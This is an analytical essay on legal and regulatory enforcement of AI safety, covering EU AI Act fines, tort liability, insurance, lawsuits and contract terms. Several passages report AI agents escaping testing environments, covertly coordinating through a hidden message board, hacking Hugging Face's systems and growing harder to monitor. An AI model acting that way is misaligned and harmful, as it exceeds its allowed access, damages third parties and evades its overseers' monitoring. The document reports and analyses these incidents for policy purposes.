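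Article 93 also lets the Commission turn a voluntary promise into a legal obligation. During a structured dialogue, the developer may offer to take safety measures, and the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case. The developer could not then change the commitment on its own, and the Commission can reopen the case if the developer breaks it. But Article 101, on fines, does not list breach of such a commitment as a separate offence, so the Commission might have to base a fine on the original infringement.

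Keeping a model off the market is the closest EU equivalent of an injunction. In urgent cases, the July regulation lets the Commission do this before it opens formal proceedings. This would do little about a model that the developer uses only internally in California. A recall would also do little after a developer published the weights, because anyone could keep a copy.

Before it can fine a company, the Commission must open proceedings and send the company its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to reply, and the reply can be no longer than 50 pages, excluding evidence. The Commission must also find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to act. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting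 time spent in court.

The Commission does not have to use these powers in a fixed order. It can request documents and test a model without opening proceedings, and it can fine a company without first restricting its model.

### How large a fine could be

The European Commission's text of *Article 101* caps fines at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed amount therefore applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of about $403 billion for 2025, so its maximum fine would be about $12.1 billion if the Commission counted the turnover of the whole group, as it does in competition cases.

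The spring 2026 estimate of Anthropic's revenue, nearly $20 billion a year, would put the cap on its fines at about $600 million, or 11 days of revenue. SB 53's $1 million maximum equals about 26 minutes of revenue. The actual cap in 2026 would be lower, because the AI Act uses the previous year's turnover and Anthropic has grown quickly.

With the earlier invented chances of 0.3 for detection and 0.5 for proof, a $600 million fine has an expected cost of $90 million, which is more than the $50 million gain in the earlier example of a skipped test. If delay costs $220,000 a day, also an invented figure, avoiding that expected cost would justify delaying a release by more than a year, compared with about 16 hours under SB 53.

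The Commission may set fines far below the cap, since they must be proportionate. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law with a cap of 10 per cent of turnover. The fine was about 0.15 per cent of Apple's turnover and came 13 months after the Commission opened proceedings. At the same rate, Anthropic would pay about $30 million. The expected cost at the lower odds would be $4.5 million, which would not deter a company that stood to gain $50 million. Whether the AI Act deters such a company therefore depends on the Commission's willingness to impose fines in the upper part of its range.

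Article 101 also requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. This gives companies a reason to sign, but the article does not specify how much signing should reduce a fine, or whether a signatory that broke the Code should pay more.

### What the digital omnibus changed

Shortly before the Commission's powers began, the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It mainly delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems. According to an independent guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the rules for sensitive uses, such as choosing between job applicants, moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The official reason was that technical standards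 and the bodies that assess products were not ready.

The omnibus did not delay the duties for general-purpose models. While the proposal was still under negotiation, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay did not directly affect the powers in Articles 91 to 93. News that Europe had "delayed the AI Act" could therefore mislead a frontier developer.

The amendments also expanded the AI Office's powers. According to the same guide, the office can now charge a company up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day that a breach continues. At the maximum rate, these payments would exceed the 3 per cent cap after 219 days. It is less clear whether they apply to breaches of the safety duties in Article 55. The guide describes them as covering model developers, but the new powers seem designed for AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company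 builds on its own model. The Commission already had separate powers over the models themselves.

### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. The Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web reports in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) that there were more than 30 recipients. Some requests concerned safety and security, and others concerned copyright and transparency. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

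By 11 September, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. That day, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to "get their house in order". He added that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Calling the Act "fully enforced" was premature, because the Commission had so far only asked questions.

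The two companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Commission's AI Office found these insufficient and then sent the companies formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the office was asking developers about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

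In November the Commission asked further questions about the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open in December or January (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson responded that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. There is therefore no public decision yet on what Article 55 requires, and the Commission has not announced evaluating or restricting any model.

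### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing

The main legal obstacle to a case against either company is the Act's exemption for research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research or prototyping that have not yet been put on the market. Article 2 contains a second exclusion for such work, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that these provisions leave the Commission without authority over the summer's tests.

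Whether the research exemption applies depends largely on which models the companies were testing. The exemption covers work before a model goes on the market, so it should not protect a company that was testing a version it already sold in Europe. For an unreleased model, the Commission can point out that Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from "the development" of a model as well as from its use. A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, states that the exemption does not remove a developer's duties once it markets the model (quoted in *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7*, 2024).

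The Commission could therefore argue that a developer that later sold the model should have assessed the risk that it would escape during tests. People familiar with the matter described a similar theory to Bloomberg. The companies can answer that they had no duty at the time of the escape, and that a later sale cannot turn a lawful test into an offence. The Commission's argument is plausible if the model went on sale soon after the escape, but weak if it was never sold.

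Article 2 also has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which remains covered by the Act. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory. An accidental escape does not fit that description well, even when the agent breaks into another company's servers.

A developer could also keep a powerful model for its own staff instead of releasing it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as being on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Models used only for internal processes are exempt, unless they pose systemic risk. But the Act defines putting a system into service by reference to use "in the Union", and the leading US developers do much of their research in California. A model that only their staff in San Francisco use would probably fall outside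 the Act. SB 53 does cover the risks of internal use.

### What counts as a serious incident

Developers must report serious incidents, but it is debatable whether the attack on Hugging Face was one. The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious injury to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, and a developer could argue that none of these harms followed.

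The Code's list is wider and includes serious cybersecurity breaches, which signatories must first report within five days of learning of them. A signatory that did not report an attack like July's would have trouble claiming that it had followed the Code. But the Code is voluntary and cannot widen the Act's definition, so the Commission could fine the company for not reporting only if the attack also met that definition.

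Another difficulty is that the Act's definition of a serious incident refers to AI systems, while Article 55 regulates models. This probably matters less for agents, since the Commission regards them as typically being AI systems with a general-purpose model inside. Recital 115 also refers to serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model". This supports the argument that an accident during testing can count, though a recital cannot create a duty on its own.

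The Commission has done little to settle the question. Its draft guidance on serious incidents, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), covers high-risk systems but not reports under Article 55. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU under the Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The company may have done so as a precaution, so its report does not show that it accepts the wider reading. A developer with a less public incident would have more reason to adopt the narrower reading.

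### The burden on developers

The companies mainly complain that the rules will slow AI down in Europe. When Google signed the Code in 2025, it warned that steps that delayed approvals or exposed trade secrets could harm Europe's competitiveness. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

Developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model, which weakens Google's point about approvals. They do have to finish their own assessments first, which takes time, but a careful developer would do much of that work anyway. The documentation is probably a greater burden for a small developer than for Google, and the Act's threshold has no revenue test that would exempt a small company that trains a very large model.

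The worry about secrets is more justified now than in 2025, because the July regulation allows the Commission's evaluators to see model weights. The evaluators must keep what they learn confidential and follow security protocols, but each additional person with access is another target for a thief. Switching off the logs also removes a record that the developer might need to detect a theft. The Commission has a good reason to want the logs off, since a company that could watch the tests could train its next model to pass them. But the arrangement is fair only if the Commission's security is about as good as the developer's.

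Not all of the industry wants lighter enforcement. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, criticised Europe's "silence" after the first intrusion, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. A Commission official told the same outlet that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers. Several campaign groups have since urged EU leaders to use evaluations, market removal and fines where necessary. In their open letter, which Uuk summarises, they object that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those claims independently, including how much computing power a company used and what its safety tests found.

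## Liability for harm, and insurance

Fines under SB 53 and the EU AI Act go to governments. Anyone injured by an AI model must seek compensation separately, usually under tort law, which covers wrongful injury. Courts can apply tort law to AI developers without a new statute, and damages could be many times SB 53's maximum penalty.

### Proving negligence

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a developer's test and deletes a hospital's records, and a patient dies because her doctors cannot look up her allergies. The developer had promised in its safety framework to run a loss-of-control test before any such experiment, but its staff skipped it. The patient's family would probably sue for negligence. They would have to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused her death, and that they suffered a loss the law compensates.

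Duty is probably the easiest of these to prove in California, where everyone is responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that developers owe a duty to their customers and perhaps to members of the public who use or interact with their products. The patient neither used nor interacted with the product, so her family would rely on California's broader rule.

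A court decides whether there was a breach by asking what a reasonable developer would have done. One method compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. If a safety test costs $1 million and skipping it creates a 1 per cent chance of $200 million in harm, the expected harm is $2 million, so skipping the test is careless by this method. Scholars dispute the formula, and in practice experts might disagree about the 1 per cent by a factor of a hundred.

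The family must then show that the test would have made a difference. If the model would have passed it, skipping it did not cause the death. They must also show that the harm was foreseeable. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that if neither the developer nor the user can foresee how an agent will cause harm, this requirement becomes "a legal fiction applied retroactively". But courts usually require only that the general type of harm be foreseeable, and a company that tests whether its models can hack should foresee a break-in. The paper's harder problem is how to divide the blame among a developer, the business that deploys an agent and the person using it. It proposes relying mainly on the log of what the agent and its user did, which a victim would often have to obtain from the developer.

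A developer has a better defence when a criminal misuses its model, because a later wrongful act can break the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes allowing this defence only if the criminal needed a sophisticated jailbreak (a technique for getting around a model's safeguards). If any jailbreak were enough, a developer could build weak safeguards and blame whoever defeated them.

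Negligence law also leaves many real losses uncompensated. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, local businesses sued for lost income, and California's Supreme Court held in 2019 that they could not recover purely economic losses in negligence. A shop that lost a week's sales because an AI agent had shut down its payment provider could face the same obstacle.

### Using a broken safety framework as evidence

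The skipped test would help the hospital patient's family prove breach. US courts often let juries consider a company's own safety rules as evidence of what careful conduct requires, although breaking a rule does not by itself prove negligence. Internal documents can also show what the company knew. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a developer with safety logs and risk assessments has a duty to act on them.

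That argument draws on a 1932 case about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. Few tugs carried radios then, but the court held the owners responsible because a radio would have brought them the weather warnings. A precaution can therefore be legally required even if most of an industry neglects it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) applies this reasoning to plans for halting dangerous development, which US government guidance recommends and many developers did not appear to have. It concludes that a developer without such a plan is already in breach of its duty of care. That goes too far, since the guidance is voluntary and a court could find that a developer had taken other adequate precautions. But the tugboat case would help a plaintiff if every developer had dropped its promise to pause.

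California also presumes negligence when someone breaks a statute and causes the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent. Because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework, the family could argue that skipping the test triggers this presumption. The developer could answer that SB 53 was meant to prevent catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, not a single death. No court has decided whether the presumption applies.

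Companies can fairly object that this punishes them for promising a lot. If one developer promises ten tests and runs eight, while another promises two and runs both, the first was more careful but has the more damaging record. New York's highest court has held that a plaintiff cannot use an internal rule as evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. That protects the ambitious developer, but it also means that tort law does not enforce the part of a promise that goes beyond ordinary practice.

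A better approach would be for courts to let jurors see the framework and instruct them to judge the company's conduct against that of a reasonable developer. The company that ran eight tests could point out that its rival ran two, and the rival would have trouble arguing that more tests were impractical when a competitor was running them. This would reduce the penalty for ambitious promises but not remove it, since a lawyer could still sway jurors by pointing out that the company broke its own rule.

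### Whether a chatbot is a product

Under product liability law, an injured person may not have to prove carelessness. In California, a manufacturer is liable if a defect in its product causes injury, even if it took reasonable care. Under one test for a defective design, the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This greatly helps the plaintiff when the developer has most of the evidence. Injured bystanders can also sue.

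Product liability applies only if the injury was caused by a product that had reached the market. The agent in the hospital example was still being tested, so the family would probably have to rely on negligence. Software companies have also long argued that they provide services or publish speech rather than sell products.

The main ruling against that argument came in a case about Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. Megan Garcia sued its developer and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as a lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. The judge also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbots' output was protected speech.

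The ruling only allowed the case to continue, and it does not bind other courts. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

Other courts may soon have to answer the question. Bernard and Hendrix report that Tech Justice Law, a litigation group, and its co-counsel filed four complaints against OpenAI in California's courts on 14 October 2026, having already filed a dozen. A single coordinated proceeding now covers many of them. The new cases include a negligence claim over the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). A judgment in these cases could make it much easier to sue over a product's safeguards, but it would be less relevant to a model that escapes before it goes on sale.

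### The computer-crime suit against OpenAI

Some statutes let victims sue directly. California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act makes it illegal to knowingly access a computer without permission, or to cause someone else to do so, and lets the computer's owner sue for damages and an injunction. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face was the obvious company to bring such a claim, but it did not.

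Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI, but Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, did on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, cited "structural reasons" for Hugging Face's inaction. He did not elaborate, but victims often have commercial reasons not to sue a powerful company in their own industry. Because LASST does not own the computers, it is suing over the alleged crime under the Unfair Competition Law, and must show that it lost money or property itself.

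LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, campaigners and the public about the attack. It is asking for an injunction rather than damages. The injunction would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. In *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), Whitmer says he hopes such an order would push the whole industry to change how it develops models.

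#### The defence that the AI acted on its own

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". This removes what would be OpenAI's most natural defence, that its agents did the hacking and nobody at the company told them to.

Legislators passed the rule as a precaution. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) found no case in which a defendant had succeeded with such a defence, but it described one in which a defendant had tried. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

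The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology lobby group, feared that the bill would stop companies from presenting any evidence about how an AI had behaved. The final text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), addresses much of that concern because defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame. Section 1714.46 stops a company from blaming its AI for the harm, but does not make the company liable for everything the AI does.

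#### What LASST still has to prove

The computer-crime law requires knowledge, so LASST has to show who knew what. It argues that the agents knowingly entered Hugging Face's systems, and that OpenAI's staff caused this with actual knowledge or "willful blindness", meaning that they deliberately avoided learning the truth. A court may be reluctant to treat an agent's reasoning as a company's knowledge. The claim about the staff is more conventional, and LASST supports it with dates taken largely from technical reports by OpenAI and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models:

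| Date in 2026 | What LASST alleges |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, an internal software tool |
| 26 June | Agents took administrator control of the tool |
| 5 July | OpenAI took the compromised tool offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests, and agents soon rebuilt their hidden message board |
| 10–11 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |

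If OpenAI's staff understood on 5 July that agents had escaped, restarting the tests two days later looks reckless. If they thought they were fixing an ordinary software fault, it looks like a mistake, and even a careless mistake is not enough for willful blindness. Emails from those two days could decide the issue. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that LASST also alleges that about 1,200 agents used the hidden channel and about 700 joined the attack. Activity on that scale makes the company's monitoring look poor, but it does not show that anyone saw it happening.

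Section 1714.46 may also help LASST less than it would help Hugging Face. It applies to harm "to the plaintiff", and LASST's harm is the time its staff chose to spend on briefings. OpenAI can argue that its agents did not cause that choice. It can also argue that the proposed injunction repeats existing law, and judges are often reluctant to issue such orders. With the injunction in place, however, OpenAI could be held in contempt of court if it knowingly caused another break-in.

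An OpenAI spokesperson called the incident serious but the lawsuit "completely without merit", without explaining why. No ruling in the case had become public by early December. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint shows that Whitmer and LASST's co-counsel, Gerstein Harrow, have since joined the legal team for the four non-profits suing five developers. They are therefore trying two versions of the same approach, and the narrower suit is more likely to produce an order that a judge could supervise.

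### Harms larger than the company

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a company worth $50 billion is considering a release with a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected liability is only $50 million. A safeguard that would remove the risk for $200 million would be worth the price to society, but not to a company that cares only about money.

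The largest developers are now worth much more than $50 billion, but that would not close the gap in this example. Even if OpenAI reached the roughly $1.4 trillion valuation it was seeking, victims could not collect anything close to that sum, because much of the valuation reflects hopes of future profit that would vanish after a trillion-dollar disaster. Victims might also wait years for a judgment, and no one could sue if a model caused human extinction.

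One response is to copy the rules for nuclear power. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable models should be liable for specified catastrophes even if they were careful. Only the developer would pay, and the law would cap the amount. In the United States, nuclear operators have to carry private insurance and then contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. The insurance and the pool together provide roughly $16 billion.

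A liability cap seems to make the deterrence problem worse. The paper argues that bankruptcy already caps what a company pays, and that insurers will offer more cover if they know the maximum loss. This argument is convincing only if the cap is close to what the company could pay. A $16 billion cap on the company worth $50 billion would reduce its expected liability from $50 million to $16 million. Making the developer the only liable party also simplifies lawsuits, but a business that deployed the model carelessly would pay nothing.

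### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed a way to make companies pay for risking disasters that would bankrupt them. When a company causes a smaller harm that is correlated with an uninsurable catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, so that the company pays for the risk while it still has the money.

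In the example, the company's expected liability is $950 million less than the expected harm. Suppose the same release also has a 10 per cent chance of a near miss that does $10 million of damage. A court could make up the shortfall in deterrence by adding $9.5 billion in punitive damages whenever the near miss occurred, since 10 per cent of $9.5 billion is $950 million. The company could afford the award, and it would have good reason to buy the $200 million safeguard.

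*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that such awards might violate the Constitution's guarantee of due process. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, and this award is 950 times the compensation. Weil's supporters could cite a 1993 case in which the court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a $19,000 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage. But in 2007 the court barred juries from punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the case, and almost all the victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside it. California also requires malice, oppression or fraud for punitive damages, so its legislature would have to change the law before courts could impose them for carelessness.

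The paper also doubts that courts could find harms that reliably indicate a larger danger, or that companies would learn much from the awards. The jury example supports this doubt. If the jury put the chance of catastrophe at 0.01 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, the award would fall from $9.5 billion to $950 million, and no experiment could show which figure was right. A developer would know that near misses were expensive but not which precautions would reduce the damages.

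Even so, an imprecise award could be better than none. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face did limited damage compared with what a similar escape might do to a power grid, so compensation for that damage alone would reflect little of the risk. Concealment is a more serious practical problem than imprecision, because a company facing a $9.5 billion award for a near miss would have a strong reason to hide it, and near misses are much easier to hide than disasters.

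### What insurance can add

An insurer has a reason to examine a developer before anything goes wrong. It can charge the developer more if it is careless, inspect its safeguards, and refuse to pay if it breaks a condition of the policy. A safety commitment could become one of those conditions, so a developer that promised to test each model before release could lose its cover by skipping a test, even if no regulator noticed.

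Suppose an insurer sells $20 billion of cover against a catastrophe that has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening. Its expected payout is $20 million, so it must charge at least that. If better testing halves the risk, the fair price falls by $10 million, which the developer saves immediately. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses about $20 billion as its practical test because insurers could feasibly cover all or most of that amount.

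A developer has little reason to buy this cover voluntarily, because a $1 trillion disaster would bankrupt it with or without $20 billion of insurance, and the money would go to the victims. A legislature would therefore have to make the cover compulsory. The developer would then pay the $20 million premium as well as risking its own $50 billion, which would bring the expected cost of the release to $70 million. That is 7 per cent of the expected harm, so insurance of this size would narrow the gap but leave most of it.

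#### Why insurers exclude or cap AI risks

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) uses six criteria to judge whether a risk is insurable, including whether losses occur at random and whether anyone can estimate their probability and severity. House fires satisfy both well, because insurers have decades of data and a fire in Leeds does not make one in Lisbon more likely. Advanced AI satisfies them poorly, because there are few past losses to study and a fault in one popular model could harm thousands of policyholders on the same day.

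Insurers have acted on these worries. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources thought that figure too high. The full $300 million would be 1.5 per cent of the $20 billion test.

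Many older policies neither include nor exclude AI. Insurers call this silent exposure, because they may have to pay for a risk they never priced. An explicit exclusion shows customers that they aren't covered, which might lead them to demand specific cover, but until they buy it victims could be worse off. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) urges governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for exclusions and to require the frontier developers they buy from to have explicit AI cover. Two of the co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which would probably benefit from such a requirement, but the recommendation makes sense because a government contract gives a developer a reason to buy cover that it might otherwise refuse.

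Private insurers cannot cover an existential catastrophe at any price. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government charge developers a premium based on their risk and act as the insurer of last resort. Unlike Weil's punitive damages, the premium would be due before an accident, and developers could lower it by adopting particular safeguards. But officials would still have to estimate the risk, and they would face heavy lobbying over their estimates. The paper acknowledges that a government could not pay for an existential disaster either, so the premiums would be useful mainly for changing how developers behave.

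### Europe's withdrawn liability directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims prove negligence. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim showed that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could have presumed, in some circumstances, that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. The presumption would have helped a victim who could prove that a developer had skipped a test but could not explain what had happened inside the model.

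The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Industry groups had argued that it duplicated other rules and would add to legal uncertainty. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake that would leave victims with a patchwork of national laws.

Critics of the withdrawn directive were partly right that it duplicated the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI, and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the revised directive, victims do not have to prove carelessness, and courts can order disclosure and presume a defect or causation in difficult cases. But only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, such as death, injury, damage to property not used solely for work,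 and loss of data not used for work at all. A company in Hugging Face's position could not use it, and neither could someone whom an AI system unfairly rejected for a loan. The withdrawn directive might have helped the rejected applicant sue for negligence under national law.

### Trading certification for protection from suits

Some proposals would reduce developers' liability if they accepted outside checks. Under *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a developer could volunteer for certification by a private body and in return receive a safe harbour, or protection from tort claims over users' misuse of its model. If a terrorist used a certified developer's model to plan an attack, the victims could not sue the developer in tort. People could still sue over harm from the developer's own use of its model, and the developer would still have duties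 under statutes such as consumer-protection laws. The hospital patient's family could therefore still bring their case.

Supporters argue that juries are poor at setting technical standards after a disaster, when omitting any precaution looks foolish. With a certificate, a developer would know in advance what it had to do. Companies would also have more reason to submit to inspections that no law requires. *Acting with AI* warns that unpredictable liability could discourage innovation or drive developers to other jurisdictions, and a safe harbour would reduce that risk.

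Victims would lose their claim even if the certifier had made a mistake. Certifiers might also compete for business by being lenient, since a developer can choose the least demanding one. Once certified, the developer would have less reason to fix a danger that the standard had missed. Other companies' frameworks would also have less legal effect, because a plaintiff could no longer use them to show that a careful developer would have done more.

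The framework also includes a weaker version in which certification creates a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. Victims would have to overcome it, for instance with emails showing that the developer knew its safeguards did not work. This version is better because a developer that followed a good standard would usually win, while one that hid a known fault could still lose. It would work only if victims could obtain such evidence before a judge dismissed their case.

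Auditors want protection too, since a developer might sue a researcher who probes its model without permission. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for good-faith auditing and safety research if auditors follow established best practice. They add that the safe harbours should not create "a liability gap". If an auditor negligently certifies a dangerous model, the auditor and the developer that paid for the certificate should not both escape responsibility.

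## Contract clauses and company charters

A contract, or a charter that directors have to follow, can bind a developer to a safety promise before anyone gets hurt. Neither needs a new statute, but someone inside the arrangement must be willing to enforce the promise. In 2026 the US military tried to remove two restrictions from its terms with Anthropic, and the lawsuits that followed show how much pressure a large customer can put on a developer to drop such a clause.

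### The contracts that contain safety terms

| Contract | Typical safety term | Who usually enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and business customer | A list of harmful uses the customer must avoid | The developer, by cutting off access |
| Developer and government buyer | Limits on military or surveillance use; security requirements | Either side |
| Developer and cloud provider | The provider may suspend illegal or dangerous activity | The provider |
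| Developer and investor | Rights to information, board seats, conditions on payment | The investor |
| Developer and rival | Access to each other's models for testing | Either side, within the limits of antitrust law |

Most terms in AI developers' standard contracts restrict the customer. Anthropic's users, for example, agree to avoid certain "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready", wording that a federal court quoted in 2026. Developers seldom promise in these contracts to test their own models.

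Other clauses determine whether anyone can act on a breach. An audit right lets one party inspect the other's records. A suspension clause lets a supplier cut off access quickly, while a termination clause ends the contract, often after a period of notice. An indemnity requires one party to cover the other's legal costs and damages. Developers commonly offer business customers an indemnity for copyright claims, but a customer would usually have to negotiate for one that covers an AI agent breaking into a stranger's computers. A cap on liability limits how much a party can recover in total.

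Investors can ask for more because they decide whether to provide the money. The agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025 required an independent panel of experts to verify any claim by OpenAI to have built artificial general intelligence, since some of Microsoft's rights depended on the date. The panel was meant to protect Microsoft's commercial interests, but an investor could also use an independent panel to check a safety test.

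### Why the clauses seldom protect the public

Suppose a hospital group pays a developer $2 million a year for an AI agent, and the contract requires the developer to test each new version for loss of control. The developer skips a test. If nothing goes wrong, the group has received a working product and would struggle to prove any loss, so a court might award it a token sum. If the agent destroys $30 million worth of records, the contract's liability cap would limit how much the group could recover. Software suppliers often set the cap at a year's fees, which in this case would be $2 million.

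The patients could not sue under the contract, and the hospital's managers might waive the test if the new version saved their staff a lot of work.

The hospital would also have been lucky to get the clause, because developers write their own standard terms and most customers have to accept them. A few customers are large enough to rewrite the terms, but they may not choose to make them safer.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

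US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the terms. The department's version of Anthropic's usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

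Anthropic had almost no means of enforcing those two restrictions. Judge Rita Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit", since the company could neither block a forbidden use nor see what the department was doing with the model. The chance of detection, p in the deterrence condition set out earlier, was therefore close to zero. If Anthropic had learned of a breach, it could have tried to end the arrangement, but it would have had trouble getting a court to stop the conduct, because the federal court that hears most large contract claims against the government generally awards money rather than injunctions.

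#### What each side wanted

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, calls that wording highly unusual. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to give up the last two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons without human control. He also argued that existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans, so a use could be lawful and still dangerous.

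The department objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the department could carry out. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the department call the company in real time if it needed an exception. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Before the department acted, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

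The America First Policy Institute makes the department's case well in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It argues that a company may decline the government's business but cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can't remove Anthropic's executives, and a phone call during a battle is a poor way to settle what a contract means. This is a good reason for the department to buy from someone else, which Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do, but a weaker reason to punish Anthropic for declining.

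#### What the government did

On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners. He also raised the possibility of obtaining Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods for national defence. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

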